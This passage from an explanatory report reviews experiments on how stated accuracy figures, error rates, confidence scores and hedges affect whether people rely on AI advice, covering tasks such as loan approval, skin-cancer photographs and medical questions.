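Stories about AI errors may also affect how users interpret a stated error rate. In three of four findings in Ancker and colleagues' review, anecdotes about people harmed by a treatment made the harm seem more likely, even when readers had the true rate. News reports about chatbots consist largely of such anecdotes, and a user who has just read about a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose may think an error rate of 8 in 100 is far too low.

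The ten trials of words and numbers also didn't test how well people remember a rate over time, because participants answered questions straight after reading the leaflet. Someone who sees an error rate when they sign up for a chatbot may not need it until weeks later, when they ask about a dose. Even a format they understood well at first may be no help by then, which is a reason to repeat the rate where users ask their questions.

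The experiment with the faces would be a good basis for testing formats directly on AI errors. Kovach and colleagues gave all their informed participants the same percentages, so they couldn't compare formats. A follow-up could tell one group that the AI is right about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. It could tell a second group that 66 of the AI's 90 "over" verdicts and 56 of its 70 "under" verdicts were right. If counts help here as they do with medical tests, more people in the second group should realise that an "under" verdict is more likely to be right.

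## What happens when users are told a system's overall accuracy?

Telling people an AI system's accuracy can change how often they follow it, but usually by less than the figure would justify, and sometimes not at all. Most experiments on this predate today's chatbots or copy the older design, in which a small model answers yes-or-no questions and participants have no source to check its answers against.

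### Speed dates and hotel reviews

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their date again. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 participants each read information about 40 real dates. For each date, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. These figures were true because the researchers had built a model for each one. But on the 40 dates in the experiment, all the models made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time, so any difference in reliance had to come from the stated figure.

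He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they were given no accuracy figure or one of 60–70%, and only about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%. Someone who believes a model is right 90% of the time, and has no special insight into the case, does best to agree with it every time. Very few participants had a good reason to disagree, since only 68 of the 1,994 were at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates.

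After those 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's. The stated accuracy then mattered less, explaining about 1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. The effect was still statistically significant, so He and colleagues go slightly too far in describing it as cancelled out.

The effect of stated accuracy disappeared in one version of the second experiment, in which the screen showed that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After seeing that score, people who had read "90%" followed the model no more than people who had read "60%". When the screen showed a perfect score, the stated accuracy still made a difference. In the third experiment, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, it made a difference even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two figures were further apart.

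Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found a much larger effect. Their participants, 80 in each group, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Unaided participants were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Those shown the model's verdict were right 62% of the time, and those also told that the model was about 87% accurate were right 75% of the time. Participants who always followed the model would have been right about 87% of the time.

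The researchers then told other groups that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people who were told 50% followed it more often than people who were given no figure. Half the reviews were genuine, so a model with 50% accuracy would be no better than guessing. Almost any figure seemed to make the model look more credible. People also followed the model more when the researchers highlighted words in the review at random.

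The 50% figure had no clear effect when the message added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". People who saw this longer message followed the model about 10% less often than people who saw the figure alone, and roughly as often as people who were given no figure. Medical research has mostly found that percentages and counts make a chance seem equally large, so the switch to a count may not explain the drop. Repeating the figure may have mattered instead, or "5 out of 10" may have reminded people of a coin toss. Lai and Tan didn't test these possibilities separately.

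The people who read the longer message also judged fewer reviews correctly, because they took the stated figure more seriously and it was false. The model was actually right 87% of the time. Clear wording improves decisions only if the stated rate is accurate for the user's cases.

### Loans, trains and weather forecasts

He and colleagues wanted to know whether people respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't understand them. In their first study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, using details such as income and credit history. They could revise each decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned a small bonus for each final decision that was correct.

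One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with an analogy: the AI was about as reliable as French trains are punctual, as a five-day weather forecast, or as the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid.

| | Recommendation only | With "75%" | With "75%" and an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 92 | 102 |
| Correct final decisions | 54% | 55% | 48% |

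The AI was right on 7 of the 10 loans, so all three groups would have done much better by copying it. Telling participants that the AI was 75% accurate made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it, switched to its answer or decided correctly. The analogies didn't increase reliance either, and the group that read them made significantly worse decisions. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that the comparisons drew attention to the risk of following the AI. One participant wrote, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time", so comparing the AI to a forecast was unlikely to help that person understand 75% accuracy.

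The researchers also expected analogies to help people who are uncomfortable with numbers. They measured numeracy with a self-rating questionnaire because earlier participants had found tests stressful. Numeracy was not significantly related to reliance, with or without an analogy. The least numerate quarter of participants were correct slightly more often than the most numerate quarter (55% against 50%), but this difference could easily be chance.

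In the second study, 248 people each judged 12 loans, four with each analogy. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (average ratings of 5.1 and 1.7 out of 6), but relied on the AI to the same degree with both analogies. This suggests that the choice of analogy matters little. The study had no group without an analogy, so it can't confirm that analogies in general are useless.

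He and colleagues conclude that better understanding of a system's accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to better reliance. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it is unclear whether the analogies improved anyone's understanding. People who were familiar with their analogy rated their own understanding of the system higher, but the three groups in the first study didn't differ on this measure. Some participants said the percentage was clear enough by itself. Unlike Kovach and colleagues, the researchers didn't ask people how often they expected the AI to be right, so we can't tell whether the message failed to change people's beliefs or changed them without affecting their decisions.

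A third possibility is that people already expected roughly the accuracy they were shown. Someone who assumes that an AI is right about three times in four has no reason to act differently after reading "75%". Yin and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since only the figures of 90% and 95% increased reliance. To test it, researchers would have to ask participants to estimate the AI's accuracy before showing them the figure.

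### Do people overrate their own skill?

He and colleagues think participants ignored good advice because they overestimated their own ability, as people with little skill at a task tend to do (the Dunning–Kruger effect). *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also links overestimating one's own competence to poor reliance on AI. The loan studies can't show whether this explanation is right, because participants never estimated their own scores.

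The loans were also unusually deceptive. In a pilot study, 20 people without an AI got only 43% of them right, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People in the main study went along with about 79% of the AI's wrong recommendations but only 65% of its right ones, as calculated from their average accuracy and agreement. This is probably because their own first answers were wrong more often than right, and so tended to match the AI's mistakes.

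Overconfidence could explain why people rejected so much good advice. But a person who makes the same mistake as the AI doesn't have to choose between the AI's judgement and their own, so even someone with a realistic view of their own skill would have accepted most of those wrong recommendations.

The best support for the overconfidence explanation comes from Yin and colleagues. People agreed with the model more often after seeing the screen with its score and their own, whatever accuracy they had read at the start. This included people who had expected 95% and then learned that the model scored 80%. They probably followed it more because they saw that their own score was even lower. The researchers suggest that people try a task themselves before using a model, to find out how good they are at it. But the screen always showed both scores together, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect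 of seeing one's own.

Other evidence suggests that many people are not overconfident. When Lai and Tan asked participants how many of the 20 reviews they had judged correctly, 42% chose the right range, 40% guessed too low and 18% guessed too high. One man who overestimated his score had managed a hotel and read many guests' comment cards. Another participant got 15 right but guessed between 6 and 10, and didn't feel certain about any of the answers.

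Stating a system's accuracy may influence people most when they doubt their own judgement. Most people probably realise that they are guessing when they try to spot an invented review, but feel able to reason about an applicant's income and credit history. That would fit the large effect with hotel reviews and the lack of one with loans, but these were separate experiments with different stated accuracies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

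Earlier research on automated aids was more encouraging about reliability figures. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) found benefits in telling people how reliable an aid was at helping soldiers tell friends from enemies. One reason may be that a soldier looking at someone in the distance has little other information, whereas a person judging a loan or a date already has an opinion. The aid also does one narrow job, so users can easily tell which cases the reliability figure covers. A chatbot's overall accuracy is much harder to apply to a particular question.

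### Being told and seeing for oneself

People can learn an error rate by reading it or by watching a system make mistakes. Psychologists call the difference in how people respond to these the description–experience gap. When choosing between gambles, people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight if they read the odds and too little if they learn them by trial and error, partly because a rare outcome may not occur in a short series of tries. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) studied this gap using warnings about phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal information.

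A sensible user would combine both kinds of evidence. One standard rule treats the user's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers, S:

new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

How much weight a user should give her own experience depends on how closely her questions resemble the ones in the company's test. Suppose a company has tested 1,000 answers and states an accuracy of 92%, and 5 of the user's first 20 answers are wrong. If her questions resemble those in the test, she should give the company's figure the full weight of 1,000 answers, and her estimate should barely move, from 92% to 91.7%. If her questions are very different, she might give the figure the weight of only 20 answers, and her estimate should fall to 83.5%.

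Yin and colleagues' participants gave a lot of weight to a short record. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so it was weak evidence against most of the stated figures. The researchers warn that a few early mistakes could discourage people from relying on an accurate model. They also point out that paying attention to experience helps when a model performs worse in practice than it did in testing.

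Their experiments, however, compared a figure from earlier tests with a figure for the cases participants had just worked on. They didn't really compare telling with seeing, because participants never found out whether the model was right about a particular date and learned its "observed" accuracy from a number on the screen. It seems reasonable that people cared more about the figure for their own cases. A product might therefore have more influence if it showed users how often it had been right on questions like theirs than if it quoted a general test.

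People seem to adjust more slowly when they have to estimate accuracy from single answers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated how accurate the AI would be in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule above requires.

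*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis, found that 67% of the estimates behind that average didn't change at all after an answer. When people did change their estimate, they moved it almost as far as the rule required. Some people may have ignored the evidence, while others may not have bothered to report a change of a point or two.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who has seen a chatbot correct grammar well may therefore expect too much of its travel plans. An overall accuracy figure could make this worse by leading users to assume it applies to every task.

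Whether participants used the AI's answer depended more on how accurate they thought the AI was than on how confident they were in themselves. This is another reason to doubt that overconfidence explains most poor reliance, though the tasks were very different from judging loans.

### How much is a less accurate AI worth?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. In the first part of their experiment, 577 US adults watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on their group, they saw it fail one, three or five times, then saw a summary of the results. In the second part, they could pay for the chance to use the tool themselves, and received $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

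For each diagram, participants stated the most they would pay to use the tool, and the computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. If it succeeds 90% of the time, for example, using it for a chance at $0.50 is worth $0.45 on average.

| Error rate in the first part | Average bid | Average value of the chance at that error rate |
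|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but bids fell by only 6 cents between the lowest and highest error rates, while the value of the chance fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves in the second part, and the effort may have lowered their bids. But the same effort would lower all three bids equally, so it can't explain why they were so close together. Participants' doubts about their own instructions could explain part of it, because someone who expects to fail anyway has less to lose from a worse tool.

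The kind of error made little difference. Participants bid similar amounts whether they saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams ($0.23) or the most complex ones ($0.25). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures make a tool look unpredictable.

All the participants saw the errors and then read a summary, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of being told about errors from the effect of seeing them either. Researchers could separate the two by showing one group only the ten attempts and another only the sentence "The tool failed on 3 of 10 diagrams", then comparing their bids. Asking both groups to estimate the tool's error rate would also show whether low bids come from mistaken beliefs about that rate.

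### Accuracy labels in a market

A stated accuracy can also help people choose between systems. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people in a simulated market. Participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin cancer images, loans and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and then learned whether the answer was right.

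Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, but participants didn't know how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label with each system's accuracy in tests, either about 90% or about 65%. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the poor ones, because the researchers wanted to imitate products that do well in tests and badly in use.

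The second and third columns of the table follow from this design. The last one converts participants' average extra earnings into correct answers.

| Poor systems out of ten | Accuracy when choosing at random | Accuracy when choosing a system labelled 90% | Extra correct answers per ten decisions in the groups with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

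The labels helped by leading people who used an AI to choose a better one. They didn't significantly change how often people used one. This result is more promising than those from the loan and dating experiments, perhaps because people can easily see that 90% is better than 65% but find it hard to know what to do with "75%" on its own. Real buyers would need figures from the same test to make that comparison, but companies can now choose tests on which their products do well.

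When nine of the ten systems were poor, even those labelled 90% were right only about a third of the time. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so the best policy was not to use the AI systems. Participants still delegated about a third of their decisions to them. The labels helped participants avoid some poor systems but didn't make it clear enough that nearly all the systems were poor.

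For the last group of 30 people, nine of the ten systems were again poor, but a second label showed the quality of the data behind each one, so participants could identify the good system with certainty. They answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people without labels. Even so, they used an AI for only 58% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had used the good system throughout.

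Overconfidence may be part of the reason, but these participants had more chance to correct it than the people in the loan studies, because they learned whether they were right after each decision they made themselves. Erlei and colleagues also suggest that people like to stay in control, or still distrust an AI after learning how accurate it is. Someone who wants to make their own decisions may understand a 90% accuracy figure and still prefer not to use the AI.

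## Do confidence signals on single answers work better?

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence signal can vary from answer to answer, so the man with the headache could see that an answer about his dose is less likely to be right than most. People respond readily to such signals, but whether they then make better decisions depends mostly on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters have often tested signals that are much better or much worse than a real system would give.

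### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word as it writes. The simplest confidence score uses these probabilities, as Steyvers and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. This works less well for longer answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that the probability of producing a text may not match what users mean by uncertainty, which is closer to the chance that the text is correct. If the model could phrase a true statement in ten ways, each phrasing may have a low probability.

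Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, based on how likely the answer was to be correct. It reports that these numbers matched the model's commitment to an answer more closely than they matched the answer's correctness. Stated confidence can also be nearly constant. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

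A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If it gives the same dose in 19 of 20 attempts, the score is 95%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits longer answers into separate claims and compares each claim with the other attempts. It then turns the score into a phrase, using research on the numbers that people attach to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". If the model has learned a wrong dose, it may repeat the mistake every time and still get a high score.

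Developers can correct a raw score using past cases. They collect answers they know to be right or wrong, group them by score, and calculate how often the answers in each group were right. The table shows the results for 15 photographs of skin marks from Cao and colleagues' experiment, described below, in which an AI judged whether each mark was cancerous or benign.

| Raw score | Photographs | Average score | Verdicts that were right |
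|---|---|---|---|
| 64–79% | 3 | 73% | 2 of 3 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 81% | 2 of 3 |
| 90–100% | 9 | 96% | 8 of 9 |
| All | 15 | 88% | 12 of 15 (80%) |

The raw scores were about 8 points too high on average. Fifteen cases are far too few to correct them reliably, and Cao and colleagues evaluated the correction on a larger set of 50, where it reduced the average gap between score and success rate from 11 points to 6. The correction lowered a raw score of 94% to 85%, and one of 82% to 72%.

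Corrections of this kind usually keep the scores in the same order, so they don't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. One of the three wrong verdicts in the table was that a cancer was benign, and it had a raw score of 94%.

### Percentages and counts on skin photographs

Cao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a frequency format improves a confidence signal. Their 50 participants were mostly young and well educated, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. For each photograph, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and gave a final one. They had nothing to check the AI's answer against, so the experiment measured how much they relied on the AI but not whether they would verify its answers.

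The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four presentations, then looked at the 375 cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. If participants understood the signal, they should have switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high.

| What participants saw with the verdict | Disagreements with the AI | Did switching rise with the model's confidence? | Switches to wrong advice |
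|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 76 | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage, such as "82" | 91 | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage, such as "72" | 105 | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated score as a frequency | 103 | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the frequency version made people's switching follow the model's confidence. It also seemed to curb false reassurance. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, seeing the AI agree raised the participant's confidence by 13 points on a 100-point scale if there was no signal, but confidence fell by 2.5 points with the frequency version. However, people who saw frequencies didn't think they understood the signal any better than those who saw percentages.

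None of the versions significantly reduced switching to wrong advice, probably more because of the AI's scores than because of how the researchers displayed them. The AI was wrong about only three photographs, and nearly everyone had already made the same mistake on one of them. The other two accounted for 80 of the 86 occasions on which someone could have switched to wrong advice, and the AI's raw scores for them were 94% and 82%. The 94% photograph showed a cancer that the AI missed, and even a participant who understood the signal perfectly would have had good reason to follow the AI. At first 86% of participants correctly called it cancer, but only 46% still did after seeing the AI's verdict.

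### What "51 out of the 72" adds

For a calibrated score of 72%, the percentage version simply gave the AI's confidence as 72. The frequency version asked participants to imagine 100 similar samples. It said that the AI would predict "72 to be benign", and that "51 out of the 72" would actually be benign. The researchers got these numbers by using the score twice:

100 × 0.72 = 72

100 × 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 51

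The second line gives 51.8, which they cut to 51. Dividing 51 by 72 gives roughly 72%, so the message is consistent with the score. But although the message looks like natural frequencies, its first step divides the photographs in a way the AI never would. If 100 photographs all have a 72% score for benign, the AI calls all 100 benign, because that is the more likely of its two options, and about 72 of those verdicts are right.

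The last number changes faster than the score, which may help explain the result. A score of 60% gives 36 benign cases and a score of 95% gives 90, so participants who looked mainly at the last number saw a range of 54 points where the percentages had a range of 35. They may have responded to this exaggerated difference rather than to the use of counts. The message also specified what the number was a share of, namely similar samples, which "AI Confidence: 72" does not. A fair test of the format would compare "72% of verdicts with this score are right" with "72 of 100 verdicts with this score are right".

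The groups were also small. The three that saw a signal had 39 members in total, so about 13 people made the 103 decisions behind the main result. Cao and colleagues seem to have treated those decisions as independent, though one or two people who paid close attention to the numbers could have had a large influence. They also tested each presentation separately and didn't report a test of whether the frequency version differed from the others. The difference is large enough that it may be real. It supports trying a fuller message about what a score means, but it isn't good evidence that counts work better than percentages.

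The paper cites one earlier experiment that had a similar result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score expressed as a frequency helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

### Following labels that mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals given in words instead of numbers. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study solved only about 26%.

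On the 8 puzzles where the label fitted (right advice labelled "high" or wrong advice labelled "low"), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the 7 puzzles where the label was the wrong way round, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining 5 puzzles had "medium" labels.

The researchers call the first set calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but a single answer can't be calibrated in the usual sense. Everyone saw both sets mixed together, and the high and low labels were right in only 8 of 15 cases, little better than chance. So the experiment compares puzzles where a nearly useless set of labels happened to be right with puzzles where it happened to be wrong, rather than a good system with a bad one. The two sets also contained different puzzles and may have differed in how often the advice was right, which would affect the gain regardless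 of the labels.

People in the study took the labels at face value. They were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice if the advice was labelled "high". Putting a "low" label on right advice had a larger effect. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI's advice was right, they took the advice more often than not if it was labelled "high", but mostly rejected it if it was labelled "low". They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.5 against 1.9 on a four-point scale), but their ratings hardly depended on whether the label matched the accuracy of the advice (2.2 against 2.1).

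### Scores that are ten points off

A real system is more likely to have confidence scores that are consistently somewhat too high than reversed labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of error in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI's accuracy was 70% for all participants, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

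In the first experiment, 126 participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, the researchers told another 126 participants whether the AI's scores were too low, about right or too high. These participants also learned during practice whether each answer was correct. Both experiments then measured reliance on 30 new photographs.

| | Scores too low (60%) | Scores about right (70%) | Scores too high (80%) |
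|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, not told | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, told | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low reduced participants' accuracy by roughly 5 points. Participants turned down more good advice when the scores were too low and accepted more bad advice when they were too high. The group with accurate scores did well by the standards of this research. People without an AI got about 65% of the photographs right, so a 12-point gain would put this group at about 77%, above the AI's own 70%.

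In the first experiment, only 29% of participants noticed that the AI's confidence scores were too low, and 26% noticed that they were too high. Random guessing among the three options (too low, about right, too high) would have done slightly better. The researchers rightly conclude that such errors are hard to notice. This isn't surprising, since participants didn't have the right answers and could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own.

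After people were told about the error in the confidence scores, about three-quarters of them could describe the scores correctly, but their decisions didn't improve. Those who learned that the scores were too high adopted much less advice, both good and bad, and gained about as much accuracy as people who hadn't been told. They also lost trust in the AI's predictions, even though these were as accurate as before. Those who learned that the scores were too low should have followed the AI more, but the increase from 40% to 45% was not significant.

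The message itself may have contributed. Li and colleagues explained "overconfident" with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so a participant who subtracted 20 points from every score would have underrated the AI. Telling participants to take about 10 points off each score might have worked better.

### Learning what a score is worth

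With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants said whether the verdict was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

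| Confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Scores that were consistently too high or too low ended up as useful to participants as the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw reversed scores were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

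The researchers described what people learned with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here, b is the participant's basic trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its score. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so only b matters. Participants began with a b of about 0.6, which means they expected an AI that states 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials with scores that were too high, b had fallen to −1.9, which means they expected the AI to be right only 13% of the time when it stated 50%. After 50 trials with scores that were too low, they expected it to be right 92% of the time. Both groups had moved in the right direction, since at 50% the overconfident AI was almost always wrong and the underconfident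 AI was almost always right.

This is more encouraging than the result with the city photographs, where ten rounds of feedback didn't help. But the dots experiment made learning unusually easy. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time, and participants had no opinions of their own to interfere. A chatbot user seldom finds out straight away whether an answer was right, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Each new model may also need a new correction.

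### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots can express doubt in ordinary language, with phrases known as hedges. Kim and colleagues tested two kinds with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional search engine. Its answers were slightly edited versions of ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. Participants could also open the linked sources or search the web themselves, which makes this experiment closer to real use than the others.

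Two groups saw hedges on half of the AI's answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A third group saw the same answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
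| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Reported doing their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and gave significantly more correct answers than those who saw none. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong. But people without an AI did much better on those questions, because nearly all of them searched the web.

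The evidence that chatbots should say "I" when they hedge is weak. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects than first-person ones, and those effects weren't statistically significant, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and unhedged answers were compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. It lowered agreement from 85% to 71%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%. The clearest difference between the groups was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

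The hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants used their own web search for 34% of their answers when the AI's answer had a hedge, and for 23% when it didn't. These figures are self-reported, though. Participants said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but the software recorded clicks on the links for only 31–35%. Some participants may have counted reading the titles as using the sources.

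Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped, partly because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any added doubt useful. On answers without a hedge, the first-person group was also right more often than the group that never saw hedges (74% against 64%, though these estimates come from separate analyses). The hedges seem to have made people more careful throughout, as a general warning is supposed to do.

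Random hedges would probably do harm with a more accurate AI. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by about 4 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 8 of 100 answers wrong and hedges all 100, and users react as these participants did. They would give about 3.4 fewer correct answers on the 92 questions the chatbot got right and 0.7 more on the 8 it got wrong. With the impersonal hedge, they would give 10.8 fewer and 1.2 more. Hedging only the 8 wrong answers would avoid the losses.

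People also disagree about what a hedge means. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human, which would give them little reason to check the answer.

### Dots, traffic lights and bubbles

There is little evidence on icon arrays as confidence signals for single AI answers. The closest equivalent is the quantile dot plot, which shows a range of possible values as dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. For example, if 20 dots are spread along a scale of house prices, each dot represents a 1-in-20 chance. Kim and colleagues cite a house valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) in which these plots made people slow down and think more analytically.

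In the first experiment of *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people read descriptions of individuals and judged, for example, whether a student would pass or fail. Those who saw the AI's prediction with a picture of its uncertainty decided more accurately than those who saw only the prediction. In a second experiment, several visual displays of the uncertainty worked about equally well.

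The signal in these experiments was better than a working product could provide, because the researchers used the correct answers to make sure the scores were good. They say their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. The experiments show what people can do with an excellent signal, and suggest that the signal's quality matters more than its form.

Showing confidence as a colour or as a number can change which differences users notice. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customers' emails from eight templates. An AI ranked the templates and marked each with either a traffic light or a decimal number. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong template first and the right one second.

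| Scores of the wrong and right templates | Traffic lights | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

In the first email, the red light probably discouraged some people from choosing the right template. In the second, two yellow lights left the choice open, while the numbers made the wrong template look best. Either display can mislead, depending on the scores. Two emails are too few to show which display is better, especially since the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, for reasons Markus and colleagues couldn't explain.

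In the largest test, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, a bubble, information about sources, or no signal. The signals had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is only a minor weakness, because people need a signal before they know whether an answer is right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the signal. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the signals would have led anyone to check the answers more.

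In interviews with eight young users, the same researchers found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. A 30% chance of rain causes the same kind of confusion. One person saw confidence as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself", as a designer would hope. Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

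Results are also mixed outside the laboratory. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings, and found that different ways of presenting its uncertainty didn't affect trust and reliance uniformly.

### When the signal itself is wrong

A confidence signal helps users choose which answers to check only if the marked answers are wrong more often than the rest. The earlier chatbot made 8 errors in 100 answers and marked 20 answers "unsure". Checking 20 answers at random would find 1.6 errors on average, so the marked answers must include at least 2 errors for the marks to help. If they include only 1, the user would do better to check 20 at random, and is likely to read the 7 unmarked errors with less suspicion than if there were no marks.

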